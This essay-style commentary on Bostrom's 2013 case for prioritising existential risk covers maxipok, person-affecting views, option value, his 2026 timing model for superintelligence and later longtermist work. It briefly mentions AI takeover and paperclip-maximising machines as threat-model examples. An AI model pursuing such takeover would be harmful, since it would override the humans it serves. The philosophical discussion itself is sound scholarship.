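Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks that newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, avoid them. On surveillance, Belfield argues that Bostrom is wrong about where the danger comes from. So far, existential risks have come mostly from armed forces and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of future biotechnology and AI. Watching every private citizen would therefore require great sacrifices for little added safety. This is a strong argument against mass surveillance today, but it would no longer be convincing if weapons of mass destruction became very easy to make. Belfield discusses a hypothetical in which anyone with a microwave oven could have a nuclear weapon, but calls it contrived.

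Bostrom's warnings give someone who follows maxipok a reason to oppose permanent repression, since it may itself be an existential catastrophe. But suppose a temporary, ten-year emergency regime would lower existential risk by one in 10,000 and had a one in 100,000 chance of becoming permanent. Someone who follows maxipok would approve of it, however much people suffered in those ten years, because they would suffer in a future that counts as OK. Maximizing expected value instead would hardly help, because on the Earth-only estimate, the net reduction in risk is worth 900 billion lives, over a hundred times the number of people who would live under the regime. The danger comes from adding up harms and benefits when the stakes are vast, rather than from maxipok's particular simplification.

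Because people tend to overestimate their foresight, maxipok gives them some reason to avoid drastic measures. If nine out of ten groups that resort to such measures are mistaken, and a mistaken measure raises existential risk by as much as a sound one would lower it, these measures raise the risk on average. A person tempted by violence should therefore expect to be wrong, even if her reasoning looks convincing. But this argument relies on how such projects usually turn out, so it doesn't protect the victims when the evidence for a measure really is good.

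Restricting maxipok to impersonal altruism doesn't protect people from being sacrificed either, because a government that sacrifices some people to save humanity may be acting from that motive. Bostrom also restricts maxipok to deontologically permissible methods, which rules out murder and torture for anyone who thinks they are wrong whatever the consequences. But many people believe such prohibitions can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, as Bostrom himself believed about national sovereignty. If saving a million lives is enough to justify killing an innocent person, then reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be enough too, since Bostrom values that reduction at a hundred million lives.

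## Checking the priority against other moral views

Most of the hundred million lives in Bostrom's Earth-only result belong to people who do not exist yet. Many moral theories give such people less weight than the total view does, or none at all. Bostrom therefore lists several reasons for preventing existential catastrophe that do not depend on adding up future lives.

### Loyalty, preferences and duties

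Bostrom begins with the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as a vast project that people generally share. The project includes the pursuit of knowledge, the arts, the hope of a more just and peaceful society, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Adams thinks people owe it some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end or severely limit the project.

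A catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences. Bostrom finds it plausible that most of the world's population would favour reducing the risk after informed deliberation, even if future people had no say. The present generation may also have a duty to pass on what its ancestors left it. He argues by analogy that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

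These are good reasons to think that an existential catastrophe would be bad, but they don't establish that preventing one outweighs everything else. Someone can be loyal to humanity's shared project and still owe more to a starving neighbour. The genocide analogy supports the view that killing everyone is wrong, but it doesn't settle how much people should spend on preventing an accident. The total view gives an answer because it multiplies the loss by the number of future lives, and none of the other arguments has an equivalent step. Bostrom accepts that the priority may vary substantially between moral theories.

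The arguments also support preventing extinction better than they support maxipok. A society that permanently gave up advanced technology could continue most of Adams's project, though Bostrom would classify this as permanent stagnation. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses philosophers who want to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value. These philosophers may not count it as survival if people's descendants become radically alien, a change Bostrom thinks might be very desirable.

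Philosophers disagree about whether reasons of this kind add anything. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, grants that such views are more plausible at first, but prefers to base the reasons entirely on the welfare of future lives. If he is right, the case for survival beyond the interests of present people depends on the assumption that creating happy lives is good, which Bostrom wanted to do without here.

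### The sum for people alive today

If only the eight billion people now alive count, lowering the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths on average. That is about 15 months of deaths from all causes, at the rate of about 170,000 a day given in Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). On the Earth-only estimate, the same reduction in risk is worth 10¹⁴ lives, more than a million times as many.

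Counting years of life gives a better comparison with ordinary medicine. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 0.4 years, or about five months, to each of them. A medical advance that gave everyone another six healthy months would do them more good. The figure also assumes that extinction would happen at once. If it came decades from now, many of today's people would already have died, and the rest would have fewer years to lose.

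Whether reducing existential risk should come first then depends on how much it costs. Saving 80 million lives with bed nets would cost about $400 billion, so a government should first fund a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if it costs $100 billion, Todd's figure, but not if it costs $500 billion.

Present people would have more at stake if some of them could live to enjoy mature technology. Bostrom noted in 2013 that such technology might allow unlimited lifespans, so even people who hold a person-affecting view should consider how the whole future goes. If everyone now alive could expect another 1,400 years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 14 years to each of them. But the prospect of longer lives also gives present people a reason to develop the technology sooner.

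### Whether the date of extinction matters

Lenman (2002), whom Bostrom mentions in a note, rejects the priority more directly. *On becoming extinct* argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter when humanity dies out. Lenman thinks people can reasonably want successors who will remember them and value their work, but he says this wish belongs to particular people and should give way if the successors would suffer badly. Since every generation can have the same wish, postponing extinction would spare one generation the disappointment of having no successors but leave it to a later one. That is a much smaller benefit than the trillions of lives in Bostrom's calculation.

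Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, doubts that people need successors for their own projects to be worthwhile. Most goals, such as having a career, marrying or travelling, fit within a lifetime. He compares wanting to leave an everlasting mark to wanting to jump to the moon. If everyone stopped having children, humanity would last another 110 to 120 years, and he thinks life in those years need not be empty. He probably underrates how much ordinary work, such as basic medical research, is for people who come later. But he is right that humanity doesn't have to last a billion years for such work to be worth doing.

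Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if the principles allowing it are ones that somebody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible objections to extinction: the people who would never be born, the loss of civilization, the pain and death of existing people, and their psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. This leaves a strong case against a lethal pandemic, but a much weaker one against extinction through everyone's free choice to have no children.

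Many person-affecting theorists also hold what Jeff McMahan calls the asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable but not good to create someone whose life will be happy. It explains why a couple would be wrong to knowingly have a child who will only suffer, but not wrong to decline to have a happy one. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that McMahan's explanation of why extinction seems the worst outcome leaves out a critical step closely connected with the asymmetry.

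A strict version of the asymmetry, applied to Bostrom's numbers, could imply that preventing extinction does more harm than good, because happy lives would count for nothing. If one in a thousand of those 10¹⁴ expected lives is miserable, reducing the risk by one percentage point adds a hundred billion miserable lives and prevents only 80 million deaths. However, a defender of the asymmetry can say that happy lives do not improve the world on their own but can still make up for miserable ones. Mogensen has argued in a separate paper that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

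### Keeping the ability to find out

Bostrom also has an argument for people who don't know which of these views is right. He imagines an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other important effect. Someone might be unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake but sure that losing it would not be good. Bostrom says this person has a reason to prefer that the event not happen, even if biodiversity is in fact worthless.

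The example works because the loss might be bad and could not be good. Humanity's survival is harder to judge because on some views it could be bad. Bostrom therefore needs a further reason to preserve civilization, and he appeals to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Extinction is irreversible, but a surviving civilization could study what is valuable and then decide what to do.

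His genie shows why power is not enough. Even if everyone agreed on what to ask for, they could choose a future that looked ideal to them and was in fact dismally flawed. Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state that meets four conditions before it makes such a choice:

- (a) People have far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement.
- (b) They are far better at solving problems of global coordination.
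- (c) They have far greater technological capabilities and physical resources.
- (d) Their values have not become corrupted along the way, and have ideally improved.

Coordination and technology let people do more. Intelligence helps them predict the results and judge how good each would be, and uncorrupted values make them want to choose well. The order in which a civilization gains these also matters, because one that gained enormous destructive power before it had enough insight and coordination might not survive to acquire them. The fastest route to (c) could therefore be the wrong one.

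Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket has left the launch pad, where it could have stayed until wind and weather destroyed it, and has not yet reached space, where it could stay for much longer. Bostrom therefore proposes replacing the usual goal of a sustainable state with a sustainable trajectory, a course of development with a high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Such a course might make life less sustainable for a while, for example by using up a resource faster to develop a replacement for it.

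The rocket analogy usefully corrects the idea that slower is always safer. But engineers can calculate how much thrust a rocket needs, while Bostrom concedes that nobody knows how to minimize existential risk. A new technology might reduce the risk or increase it, and the analogy does not help to tell which.

### If successors use their options badly

Option value depends on who will make the later choices. Suppose we give equal credence to two moral views. On one, a future full of people is worth 100, and on the other it is worth −100. If humanity continues regardless, the expected value is zero. If its successors discover which view is correct and stop if continuing would be bad, the value is either 100 or 0, so the expected value is 50.

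Now suppose that the successors might be foolish or cruel and would never stop. Their future would probably be worse on both views, perhaps worth 20 on the first and −200 on the second, for an average of −90. If wise and unwise successors are equally likely, survival is worth

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−90) = −20.

On these numbers, the chance of wise successors must be above about 64 per cent before survival has positive expected value.

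*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post that collects several versions of this objection, argues that the people or machines in charge of the worst futures are unlikely to reflect carefully and agree to stop. If they were able and willing to do that, the future would probably not have become so bad. Even well-meaning successors might lose the chance if they settled space before they finished reflecting, because distance would make it hard to act together. A commenter adds that reflection helps little if the values are bad to begin with; for example, machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips might reflect at length on what color the paperclips should be.

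Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, judges the option value of reducing extinction risk to be neither clearly positive nor big. Lukas Gloor, whom the forum post quotes, thinks option value makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so, partly because later generations will know more about the world.

Bostrom can accept much of the objection. He recommends securing a future humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely", which is more than survival. Condition (d) excludes the foolish and cruel successors, and a future under their control might count as a flawed realization. He also says humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the unlikely case that it decides after long deliberation that a quick end would be best. But the argument then supports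 pursuing survival, wisdom and good values together, not survival alone, and it includes no estimate of how likely the wisdom and good values are.

### Futures worse than extinction

How much these doubts matter depends on how bad the future could be. In the last book published during his lifetime, Parfit asked whether future happiness would outweigh future suffering but, as Mogensen points out, answered only that people's descendants "might" make the future very good. Other philosophers worry about the harm people do to animals, and some think this could make human extinction desirable. But human extinction would not end all animal suffering. A pandemic engineered to kill people would probably leave most other animals alive, with nobody to help those that suffer in the wild.

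Bostrom mentions "hellish" risks, whose victims would be worse off than dead, only to set them aside in a note. This is a serious omission for a rule that treats all existential catastrophes alike. Suppose that a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Half of that probability goes to a good future worth 100, and the other half to a future of vast suffering worth −1,000. The chance of an OK outcome rises by half a percentage point, so maxipok approves. But with extinction at zero, the change in expected value is

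0.005 × 100 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −4.5.

A person who thinks such futures are possible doesn't have to favour extinction. The forum post itself recommends putting some effort into improving humanity's future if it survives. Preventing a permanent tyranny, for example, appeals both to people who mainly want to create happiness and to those who mainly want to prevent suffering.

### Bostrom's return to present people in 2026

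*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reasons from the interests of existing people, whom the 2013 paper counted only as a tiny part of the total. Bostrom assumes that superintelligent AI would make it possible to keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it at once carries a probability x of killing everyone, doing so lengthens the average life when

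(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. That figure compares an immediate launch only with never launching at all. If research can make the AI safer, waiting may be better than either.

The best launch date can differ greatly between the two moral perspectives. Suppose the risk from launching the AI is 50 per cent now and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time for present people is after about nine years, when the risk is still 19 per cent, because beyond that point ordinary deaths during the wait outweigh the benefit of lower risk. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, and a successful launch would end a background existential risk of 20 per cent per century, the best time is after about 30 years, when the risk from the AI has fallen to 2 per cent.

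Bostrom hasn't abandoned the 2013 argument. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he planned to analyse the impersonal perspective as well as the person-affecting one, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". In an online discussion of the paper, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He sees it as one possible group in a "moral parliament", in which different moral views share influence over a decision. He describes the 2013 paper similarly, as working out what follows from an impersonal perspective.

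Critics have still read the new paper as advice. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis by itself supports any particular policy, but he suggests moving quickly towards the necessary capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

One participant in the online discussion objects that existing people care about the future of humanity, so counting only their own years of life leaves out much of what they want. Bostrom replies that governments spend far less on problems such as nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now alive. This is some evidence against his 2013 suggestion that most people would favour reducing existential risk, although that suggestion was about what they would want after informed deliberation.

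Another participant objects that AI might leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than killing them. The simple model includes only death and a long, good life. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the good life is good, with no risk of immediate death, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

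## What later longtermism took from the paper and what it changed

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom offers an explanation for why so few people were trying to prevent an existential catastrophe if one would be as bad as he argues. Later longtermists kept his claim that existential risk is neglected, but changed much of his moral argument for reducing it.

### Why existential risk was neglected

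Part of the explanation is that existential safety is a public good. Suppose a country of 60 million people could buy a precaution that lowered the risk of immediate extinction by one in a million. On average, it would save 8,000 people worldwide, including 60 of the country's own citizens, and it would also be worth ten billion future lives on the Earth-only estimate. Future people cannot help pay for it, though Bostrom remarks that they would gladly pay the present generation "astronomical sums" for a slightly greater effort.

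This doesn't fully explain the neglect, because a cheap enough precaution would be worth buying for present citizens alone. If the country valued each life at $5 million, it would gain by spending up to $300 million on this precaution.

Bostrom also blames scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of people at risk. Someone who gives $50 to help one sick child may give no more to help a hundred. When everyone is at risk, people may even stop thinking of the victims as people. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and say, "Well, maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive." But someone who won't let a chance of 10⁻²⁰ settle a decision isn't necessarily making this mistake. They may understand the numbers and reject fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance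 should decide the matter if enough is at stake.

Institutions are poorly suited to the problem. They usually respond to a disaster by limiting the damage and changing the rules, which doesn't work if nobody survives. Some precautions need far more cooperation than others. Any country with a space industry could defend the whole world against asteroids, but an agreement to abandon a dangerous line of research might fail if a single country ignored it. Bostrom worried that even new research money would go mostly to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study.

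### Dung beetles and human extinction

To show how little human extinction had been studied, Bostrom charted how many papers Scopus, a database of academic publications, listed in August 2012 on dung beetles, snowboarding, zinc oxalate and human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* gives the figures as 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The Oxford Martin School's *How are humans going to become extinct?*, a BBC article about Bostrom's institute, repeated the snowboarding comparison, reporting that there had been more papers on snowboarding than on human extinction in the previous year.

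Later counts also found more work on dung beetles than on human extinction. A Scopus search in March 2020, also reported in *Endgame Philosophy*, found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both literatures had at least doubled, and the one on dung beetles was still larger, by about 21 to 1. In February 2019, a forum post titled *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* reported a Google Scholar search for work published since 2018. The search returned 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction, or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" included.

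These counts depend heavily on the search terms. The 2020 Scopus search also found 7,166 papers on genocide, and *Endgame Philosophy* points to a large literature on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered weapons. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that much research bears on particular existential risks. His chart is therefore good evidence that few academics studied human extinction itself, but poor evidence that few studied its possible causes. The forum post adds that governments and others outside academia probably spend much more on human extinction than on dung beetles. The shortage of research on extinction itself could still matter, because someone who studies how to contain ordinary epidemics may never ask what would help a few thousand people survive the worst possible one.

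*Endgame Philosophy* finds "a stunning lack of attention" to genocide among researchers on existential risk. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including the collapse of ecosystems and forced relocation. One can accept this argument without classifying those events as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's classification depends on whether societies recover from disaster, and peoples who have lived through the destruction of their own societies have experience relevant to that question.

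### Institutions and money

Bostrom saw some grounds for optimism. The concept of existential risk was only a decade old, and he thought people had hardly been able to influence any such risk before the atomic bomb. He hoped that the peace and environmental movements would take up the cause, and that a lesser catastrophe might shock people into action.

Much of the support for work on existential risk came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its largest funder in this area was the foundation Open Philanthropy. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reported in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that Open Philanthropy was spending less than $30 million a year on AI safety and governance, and that no other major foundation had made these issues a key focus. Many more organizations have since begun working on existential risk from AI.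 Thorstad's list includes charities, government institutes in Britain and the United States, AI companies and university centres.

In May 2023, one of those charities, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading AI researchers and executives. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording recalls Bostrom's title, but the phrase is common, and the statement makes a weaker claim. It puts extinction from AI on a level with other dangers, while Bostrom argues for ranking existential risk reduction above every other global public good. People could also sign the statement out of concern for themselves and their children, without any view about the distant future.

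Citations are better evidence of influence than similar wording, but a citation need not mean much. One economics index lists about 40 works that cite Bostrom's paper, nine of them in Global Policy, which published it. The list includes articles on space tourism and on co-authorship among Vietnamese social scientists. Greaves and MacAskill cite the paper for a central step in their argument, that even an extremely small reduction in extinction risk has a very high expected value, and they illustrate it with Bostrom's figure of a millionth of a percentage point. But they name Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and a dissertation by Beckstead as the precedents for their argument as a whole. Tarsney and Thomas include both of Bostrom's papers among recent defences of longtermism, and say that Bostrom and Ord place special emphasis on existential catastrophe.

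The paper's own effect is hard to isolate because its early readers helped to shape it. Bostrom thanks Beckstead, Ord, Parfit and the astronomer Martin Rees, among others, for their comments. Rees had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the year before Global Policy published the article. The paper probably gave a small group of researchers a clear statement of ideas they were already discussing, and gave others a respectable source to cite. By the time Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024, many other organizations were working on the same risks.

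### From the "long-run perspective" to longtermism

Beckstead's 2013 dissertation argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. He tried to defend this without committing to total utilitarianism or any other specific view of population ethics.

In a later post for the Future of Humanity Institute, Beckstead responded to a common complaint that the "long-run" perspective in effective altruism rests on "esoteric assumptions from moral philosophy that are highly debatable". He offered a simpler argument based on a case of Parfit's. A community can use up its resources, which will make life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer later would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Depletion therefore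 harms none of them, provided their lives are worth living. Yet it seems clearly wrong, even to many people who hold person-affecting views.

Beckstead concludes that the quality of future people's lives matters, whatever the correct explanation, and that improving N lives is N times as important as improving one. Suppose that a trillion people will live in later millennia whatever happens. A reform with a one in a thousand chance of making each life better by a hundredth of the value of a good life would be worth

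10¹² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁷ good lives.

This argument does not assume that creating happy people is good, so it appeals to more people than Bostrom's does. But it supports a different conclusion, that lasting improvements matter enormously, and leaves open whether preventing extinction does. It also requires a reform whose effects last for millennia. Beckstead admits that he has no argument against someone who thinks that importance stops growing in proportion to the numbers once they become very large.

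MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism" in about 2017 as a name for concern about the long-term future that left open how to act on it. Both then wrote books for general readers. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) keeps Bostrom's focus on existential risk. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that future people matter morally, that there could be vast numbers of them and that people today can make their lives better. It discusses both improving the values that civilization carries into the future and preventing extinction, collapse and stagnation.

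### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

The most careful statement of the view is Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which defends strong longtermism. They begin with a claim about value. In the most important decisions people face today:

- every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
- every such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

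The far future starts about a century from now. "Near-best" means achieving close to the greatest possible gain over wasting the money or time. Suppose one programme brings a benefit of 5 in the near future and 100 in the far future, while another brings 1 and 1,000. The second is better both overall and for the far future, and nearly all its benefit comes after the first century.

The effects of most actions may fade, so a large future isn't enough to support the longtermist argument. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. They think humanity's survival is another, since they expect it to last a very long time. If people can change which persistent state the world enters, and the states differ in value, the effect will be long-lasting.

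They compare the benefits with those of bed nets, which they take to save one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives rather than one. The main estimate is 10²⁴, the low one is 10¹⁸, and the "restricted" one, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, is 10¹⁴. The table shows how many lives they think $100 would save or add on each estimate.

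| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, bed nets are far better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparation. The argument then depends on the figure for AI, which is the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates like these. Bed nets would do as well only if the figure were 4,000 times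 too high, but without data it is difficult to rule out an error of that size.

The low estimate could come entirely from a one in a billion credence that humanity will fill the Solar System. Greaves and MacAskill think a much higher credence is reasonable. They ask readers whether learning that civilization had spread across many solar systems would surprise them as much as winning the lottery. They also point out that uncertainty affects the expected number of lives unevenly. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies their Earth-bound figure by a hundred. Thorstad's point about later risks still applies, though, because a long future is unlikely if the risk stays high.

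They also argue that society has options even if it knows of no good way to influence the future directly. It could pay for research into what would work, or put money into a fund for future use, although a later government might misuse the fund. Bostrom likewise recommended starting with research.

The value of further spending also depends on how much others already spend. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument, and are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Bostrom multiplies lives by probabilities without accounting for existing spending, which enters the calculation only when someone estimates how much risk the next dollar would remove.

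The 2019 version of *The case for strong longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, made a claim about "a wide class of decision situations", which the 2021 version limits to the most important ones. According to the Global Priorities Institute (2021), in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, the revision also added more evidence about ways to reduce existential risk and new sections on fanaticism and cluelessness. The same announcement summarizes a paper in which Thorstad argues that strong longtermism may hold in fewer situations than people suppose, because options with large enough long-term benefits are rare. A charity restricted to one field, for example, may not have any.

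### What changed

The table below compares Bostrom's paper with the three later works.

| Question | Bostrom (2013) | Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | Greaves and MacAskill (2021) | MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | Reducing existential risk | Reducing existential risk | Whatever has the best expected effect on the far future | Survival and better values |
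| Value or obligation? | Value, with a rule of thumb for impersonal altruists | Both | A separate claim about each | A "key moral priority" |
| Moral assumptions | Total view in the main argument, other views briefly | Several moral traditions | Total view at first, then alternatives | Future people count |
| Numbers | 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² possible lives | A one in six risk over the next century | 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ expected lives | 80 trillion future people if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal |
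| Technological maturity and space | Part of the classification and of the larger estimates | Not in the definition, but space is part of humanity's potential | Not in the definition, but the larger estimates need space or digital minds | Not needed for the basic argument |
| Improvements that avert no catastrophe | Outside maxipok | Secondary | Included, though the main examples are catastrophes | Central |

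Ord changed the priority itself the least. He wanted to reach people who do not share the total view, so he also appealed to what people owe past generations, the interests of those alive now and the virtues of a civilization that takes care of itself. Bostrom had mentioned some of these reasons, but only after his main argument. Leaving technological maturity out of the definition also helps Ord reach these readers.

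The move from existential risk to lasting influence of any kind follows from Beckstead's point that a large future makes every lasting improvement more important. Greaves and MacAskill's paper, however, broadens the definition more than the examples. Apart from extinction, they concentrate on a hostile AI taking over the world and on a dictator using AI to make an ideology permanent. Bostrom would probably count most such outcomes as flawed realizations, and so as existential catastrophes. A follower of maxipok could support almost every project Greaves and MacAskill recommend. MacAskill's book goes further by discussing how moral values change, which matters under maxipok only if it affects the chance of a catastrophe.

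The numbers became smaller because of worries about fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill say they include the lower estimates so that the case will not be "driven purely by tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios". Their figures are also expected numbers of lives, while Bostrom began with the number of possible lives. This makes the argument easier to check and to reject. Changing an input by a factor of a thousand would not overturn Bostrom's result for emulated minds, but it does affect the last column of Greaves and MacAskill's table.

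Bostrom limited his conclusion to people who already act out of impersonal concern, which let him avoid the question of whether anyone has a duty to help the far future. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that people are morally required to support longtermist efforts because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. This responds to people who accept that helping the far future would do the most good but deny that anyone has to do it. Many people who reject utilitarianism accept similar reasoning about a passer-by who could save a drowning child by getting their clothes wet.

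Choosing longtermist causes can also affect people other than the donor. If someone gives $4,000 to pandemic research instead of bed nets, she loses nothing by the choice, but a person who would have slept under a net may die. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, makes the related complaint that longtermism demands sacrifices in the present because resources are limited. The objection has some force against a duty to choose longtermist causes, though any choice between charities leaves someone without help.

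The review also describes longtermism as holding that one's "highest ethical duty" is to improve, however slightly, the odds of survival and of settling the Virgo Supercluster. This resembles *Astronomical Waste*, with an added claim about duty, more than it resembles MacAskill's book, whose argument doesn't depend on settling a supercluster or on a highest duty. Critics and defenders therefore sometimes argue about different claims. An objection to Bostrom's numbers may not affect MacAskill's argument, while MacAskill's milder premises are not enough to justify the priority Bostrom gives to reducing existential risk.

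### Work since 2025

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) chose a similarly mild formulation for *Essays on Longtermism*, a peer-reviewed collection of 30 chapters and an introduction. They roughly define longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". A person can accept this without believing that future effects outweigh all others, that creating happy people is good or that existential risk comes first. Among the editors, Greaves is a leading defender of strong longtermism and Thorstad is one of its most persistent critics.

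*Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi's January 2026 critique of maxipok, broke most sharply with Bostrom's priority. They accept strong longtermism and argue that it does not require total utilitarianism, or even neutrality about risk. MacAskill had defended strong longtermism in 2021 mainly with examples of existential risk, but he and Assadi argue that efforts to influence lasting values, institutions and distributions of power can do as much good as reducing existential risk.

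Other longtermists seem to be moving the opposite way. Thorstad observed in 2026 that they increasingly base their case on existential risk, citing Bostrom's 2013 paper as an example. If so, his doubts about the size of the risk and the value of reducing it threaten more of longtermism than they once did. Doubts about the size of the risk weaken MacAskill and Assadi's version less, because a lasting improvement is worth more if humanity is likely to survive. But their version still depends on people being able to tell which changes will last and whether they will be for the better.
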